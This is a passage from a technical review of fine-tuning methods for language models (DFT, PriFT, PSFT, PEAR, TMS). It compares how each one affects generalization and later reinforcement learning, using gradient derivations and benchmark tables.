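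However, those percentages correspond to 35, 30 and 33 questions. A difference of five questions could easily be chance, and these models are not from the experiment that produced the 16.9-point gain. The models from that experiment did show the same pattern on RLVE puzzles, which makes the explanation more plausible. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by giving both models the same number of mixed groups during RL.

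Varied solutions could also weaken a surface cue, because a word such as "discount" can't predict the method if the training set shows several methods for the same question. But the diverse selection kept several solutions for relatively few questions. In a related pair of sets with 50,000 solutions each, the diverse set contained at least two solutions for 5,910 questions, compared with 10,482 in the similar set. Solutions to the same question were about 2.3 times as far apart in the diverse set, so the contrasts were stronger but fewer. The experiments didn't vary the wording of the questions, so they can't show whether the diverse model relied less on it.

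### Solutions from the model itself

The source of the solutions matters as well as their variety. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, SFT on a model's own correct solutions preserved its general ability better than SFT on other solutions, but it helped only slightly on problems with new stories.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a similar comparison in mathematics in *On the Generalization of SFT*. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% over five benchmarks before SFT and 18.0% after ordinary SFT on 100,000 solutions from a public collection. When it was trained instead on about 140,000 of its own correct solutions, it averaged 24.0%. The two sets also differed in size and questions, so the source of the solutions may not explain the whole gap.

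Fine-tuning on another model's text can even damage abilities that have little to do with that text. When a student model learns from another model's replies to everyday chat requests, its competition mathematics scores can fall sharply, while its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly change. Replies from much stronger models can have the same effect, so imitating a weaker model isn't the only cause. How improbable the text is also predicts the damage poorly, although scores in *The Generalization Spectrum* did fall as solutions became less familiar.

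A more likely cause is that the student adopts the other model's style of reasoning, which it has not practised on hard problems. If the training prompts label which of the two models wrote each reply, the student does worse only when the prompt contains the other model's label. The student still has the ability, but whether it uses it depends on the label, which acts as a surface cue for a style of reasoning.

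A small amount of SFT on the student's own earlier chat replies usually restores most of the lost performance, even though those replies are unrelated to the mathematics tests. GRPO restores it less reliably, so developers might do better to finish SFT with some of the model's own text than to rely on RL. However, training on a model's own correct solutions can't cover problems it never solves.

### Mixing in earlier checkpoints

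Trajectory-mixed supervision (*TMS*) combines given solutions with the model's own text. It starts with an ordinary SFT run that saves ten checkpoints. Each checkpoint writes a response to every training question. A fresh copy of the starting model then trains on a mixture, with the original solutions as a quarter of the targets and the checkpoints' responses as the rest. No program checks the responses, so some are wrong.

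On mathematics, the resulting model had almost the same pass@1 as a model trained with ordinary SFT, 62.8% against 62.4%. Its pass@100 was much higher, at 74.0% against 66.0%, and about the same as after GRPO. The entropy of its final answers was also higher, at 1.28 against 0.85.

These figures suggest that GRPO would have more to learn from after TMS than after ordinary SFT. Suppose a model solves every question within its reach equally often. After ordinary SFT, its success rate on those questions would be $62.4/66.0 \approx 95\%$, and 24% of all groups of eight would be mixed. After TMS, the success rate would be 85%, and 54% of all groups would be mixed. Real success rates vary between questions, which lowers both shares, possibly by different amounts. TMS is meant as a cheaper alternative to RL, and no known experiment has run RL after it.

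### Why unlikely tokens dominate SFT

Other remedies keep the training solutions and change the loss. Wu and colleagues start by rewriting SFT as a form of RL. For a question $x$ with reference solution $y^*$, SFT follows the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. This equals a sum over all possible responses in which every term except the reference is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

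In the one remaining term, the two probabilities cancel. A sum weighted by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is an average over the model's own rollouts, so we can also write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The supervised fine-tuning gradient is a policy gradient in which a rollout gets a reward only if it reproduces the reference exactly, and that reward is one divided by the rollout's probability. The same holds for a single token. If the model gives the reference token a probability of 0.5, the reward for producing it is 2, and if the probability is 0.01, the reward is 100. Wu and colleagues argue that such large rewards make training unstable and encourage overfitting.

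The contrast between 100 and 2 overstates the difference, because the model would produce the unlikely token only about once in 100 attempts. On average, the large reward and the small chance of receiving it cancel. SFT pushes a token's raw score up by $1-p$, as in the earlier gradient formula, which is 0.99 for the token with probability 0.01 and 0.5 for the token with probability 0.5.

Unlikely tokens still dominate the update, because the model assigns high probability to most tokens in a typical solution. A token with probability 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01, so a single token with probability 0.01, which gets a push of 0.99, counts as much as 99 of these.

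### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues cancel the odd reward by multiplying each token's loss by $p$, the model's current probability for that token. The push on the token's score then becomes $p(1-p)$. They call this one-line code change dynamic fine-tuning (DFT).

| Probability of the reference token | Push in SFT | Push in DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

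DFT therefore goes further than removing a bias towards unlikely tokens. The model learns almost nothing from them, and learns most from tokens it is uncertain about.

This worked well in mathematics. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks after training on the 100,000 public solutions.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
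| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |

DFT did worse than SFT when the model had to learn new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from search users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A model usually gives a low probability to a fact it doesn't know, so DFT hardly trains on that fact.

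The same mechanism could make reliance on surface cues worse. When a question contained the phrase "right angle" but stated an angle of 60 degrees, the toy triangle model gave the correct answer a probability of only 1.8%. SFT on that question would raise the correct answer's score by 0.98, and DFT by only 0.018. With DFT, the model would therefore learn very little from such questions, which are the best evidence in the training set that the phrase is unreliable. But DFT might also prevent some cues from forming, since the model would learn less from a solution writer's unusual choices. Wu and colleagues tested DFT on standard benchmarks and did not vary the wording of training questions.

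### DFT before RL

The main DFT experiments stop before RL, but *PriFT* found that DFT checkpoints gain less from RL than ordinary SFT checkpoints. *PriFT* traces the problem to the way DFT updates its weights. A token that the model already prefers gets a larger weight, which raises its probability and then its weight again. In the paper's experiment, the probabilities of initially favoured tokens quickly approached 1, while those of the least favoured tokens moved towards zero.

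PriFT avoids this loop by taking the weights from a frozen copy of the model as it was before SFT. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this change alone raised pass@16 by 14.8 points over DFT. After RL, models that started with PriFT scored up to 9.6 points higher than those that started with other forms of SFT. The benefit dropped substantially when the developers fine-tuned the copy on as few as 2,000 examples before freezing it.

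Like DFT, PriFT could still underweight rare corrections, because it gives little weight to tokens that the original model found unlikely. If the original model already tended to rely on the phrase "right angle", it would learn slowly from the questions that contradict it. If the model began relying on the phrase only during SFT, PriFT would preserve more of the training signal from those questions than DFT would.

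### Limiting each change

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow the clipping rule that keeps RL updates small. Their method, PSFT, compares the current model with a slightly older copy of itself. For each reference token, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one,

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

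and maximises $\min(r_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon))$. With their usual setting of $\epsilon = 0.28$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 28%. The training program regularly replaces the old copy with the current model, so learning can continue in small steps. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 16 such replacements, unless training on other tokens also raises it. PSFT therefore slows down large changes without ruling them out.

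The clipping mostly affected words such as "wait" and "alternatively". In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, the same words appeared in a resignation email that the model wrote after ordinary SFT.

Zhu and colleagues trained two models on long mathematics solutions, then applied RL. The table shows the models' percentage scores before and after RL. The "other tests" are seven benchmarks outside mathematics, including IFEval, the instruction-following test.

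| Model and test | SFT, before → after RL | PSFT, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 48.0 → 52.4 | 47.0 → 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other tests | 57.9 → 59.9 | 61.3 → 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval alone | 54.4 → 53.9 | 73.0 → 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 36.8 → 40.5 | 35.9 → 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other tests | 50.5 → 53.2 | 59.3 → 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval alone | 33.5 → 31.9 | 69.8 → 71.0 |

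In mathematics, PSFT started about one point behind ordinary SFT and finished about one point ahead. The difference in instruction following is much larger. Before this training, Qwen scored 73.9% on IFEval and Llama scored 78.1%. Ordinary SFT removed much of that ability and RL did not restore it, while PSFT preserved most of it. Excluding IFEval reduces PSFT's lead after RL from 4.2 to 1.6 points for Qwen and from 8.8 to 3.7 points for Llama.

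These scores don't show whether PSFT would stop a model from ignoring a changed instruction, because IFEval tests general formatting requests, such as a word limit, rather than altered versions of the SFT instructions.

PSFT also has to start early enough. When Zhu and colleagues began with a short period of ordinary SFT, the models did slightly better in mathematics before RL, but their IFEval scores fell to 55.1% and 33.1%, about the same as after ordinary SFT alone. The later clipping did not undo the damage from that short period.

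### Weighting tokens by what comes next

PEAR, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, is designed specifically for the handover to RL. It gives a token more weight if the student would be likely to continue the solution in the same way. The weight for token $t$ is

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

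where $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the solution, $T$ is the solution's length and $\gamma$ is 0.999. Suppose that two tokens remain. The author model gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the student gives them 0.4 and 0.1. Ignoring $\gamma$, the weight is $(0.4 \times 0.1)/(0.8 \times 0.5) = 0.1$, so the current token counts a tenth as much as in SFT. In practice, limits on each ratio stop a single later token from lowering the weight by more than about 8%. Only a long stretch of unlikely text reduces it greatly.

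The reasoning is that RL trains on the student's own rollouts. If the student would almost never continue as the author did, learning the author's first step prepares it for text it will rarely produce.

PEAR may handle rare corrections better than DFT, because a token's own probability doesn't enter its weight. In the triangle example, the student might assign a very low probability to "the theorem does not apply" but, given those words, a high probability to the explanation that follows. PEAR would then still train the student at full strength towards the correct answer. This follows from the formula, but no one has tested it on questions with misleading cues.

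To test the method, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on logic puzzles and then ran RL on a different collection of puzzles. The table gives pass@1 on held-out puzzles from the second collection.

| Model | RL without SFT | SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
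| Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

In mathematics, PEAR raised the average after RL by 4 to 6 points for three of four models. The average for the fourth, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, rose from 14% to 39%, mostly because ordinary SFT suited this model so badly. After ordinary SFT followed by RL, it scored only 1% on AIME 2024. It had already learned to reason from solutions by a different model family, so the new solutions probably conflicted with its existing style.

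PEAR seems to work because it looks ahead. When Zhang and colleagues weighted each token only by its own ratio, the average mathematics score after RL was no better than with ordinary SFT for three of four models, and fell from 36% to 30% for the largest. PEAR also did better after RL than DFT and PSFT, but its developers ran those comparisons themselves, and there is no known independent test of the method. PEAR also needs the author model's token probabilities, although estimates from a similar model worked nearly as well.

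### The remedies side by side

No remedy has passed both a test on variants of the training questions and a test after RL. The last three rows of the table cover remedies from earlier sections.

| Remedy | What it changes | Result on variants of training questions | Result after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse solutions | Which correct solutions SFT uses | Not tested | Better than similar or random solutions |
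| The model's own solutions | Who writes the solutions | Small gain with new stories | No direct comparison known |
| TMS | Adds responses from earlier checkpoints | No known test | No known test |
| DFT | Gives likely tokens more weight | Not tested | Smaller gains from RL than ordinary SFT |
| PriFT | Takes token weights from the original model | Not tested | Better than other forms of SFT |
| PSFT | Limits the change in each token's probability | Not tested | Slightly better in mathematics, much better at following instructions |
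| PEAR | Weights tokens by the text that follows | Not tested | Better than SFT, DFT and PSFT |
| Varied instructions | The instructions in the training prompts | Large gain with renamed moves and new card rules | Not tested |
| Theorem lessons | Replaces solutions with lessons on theorems | Indirect: fewer errors in checking conditions | Not tested |
| Weight averaging and neuron reset | The model's weights after SFT | Not tested | Recovers most of the loss in mathematics |

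The only large gain on variants came from varying the feature that the model had learned to ignore. The remedies with good results after RL don't change the questions or instructions, so a cue in the wording remains just as predictive in the training data. Developers could combine the two kinds of remedy, for example by varying the instructions, selecting diverse solutions and training with PEAR, since each changes a different part of SFT.
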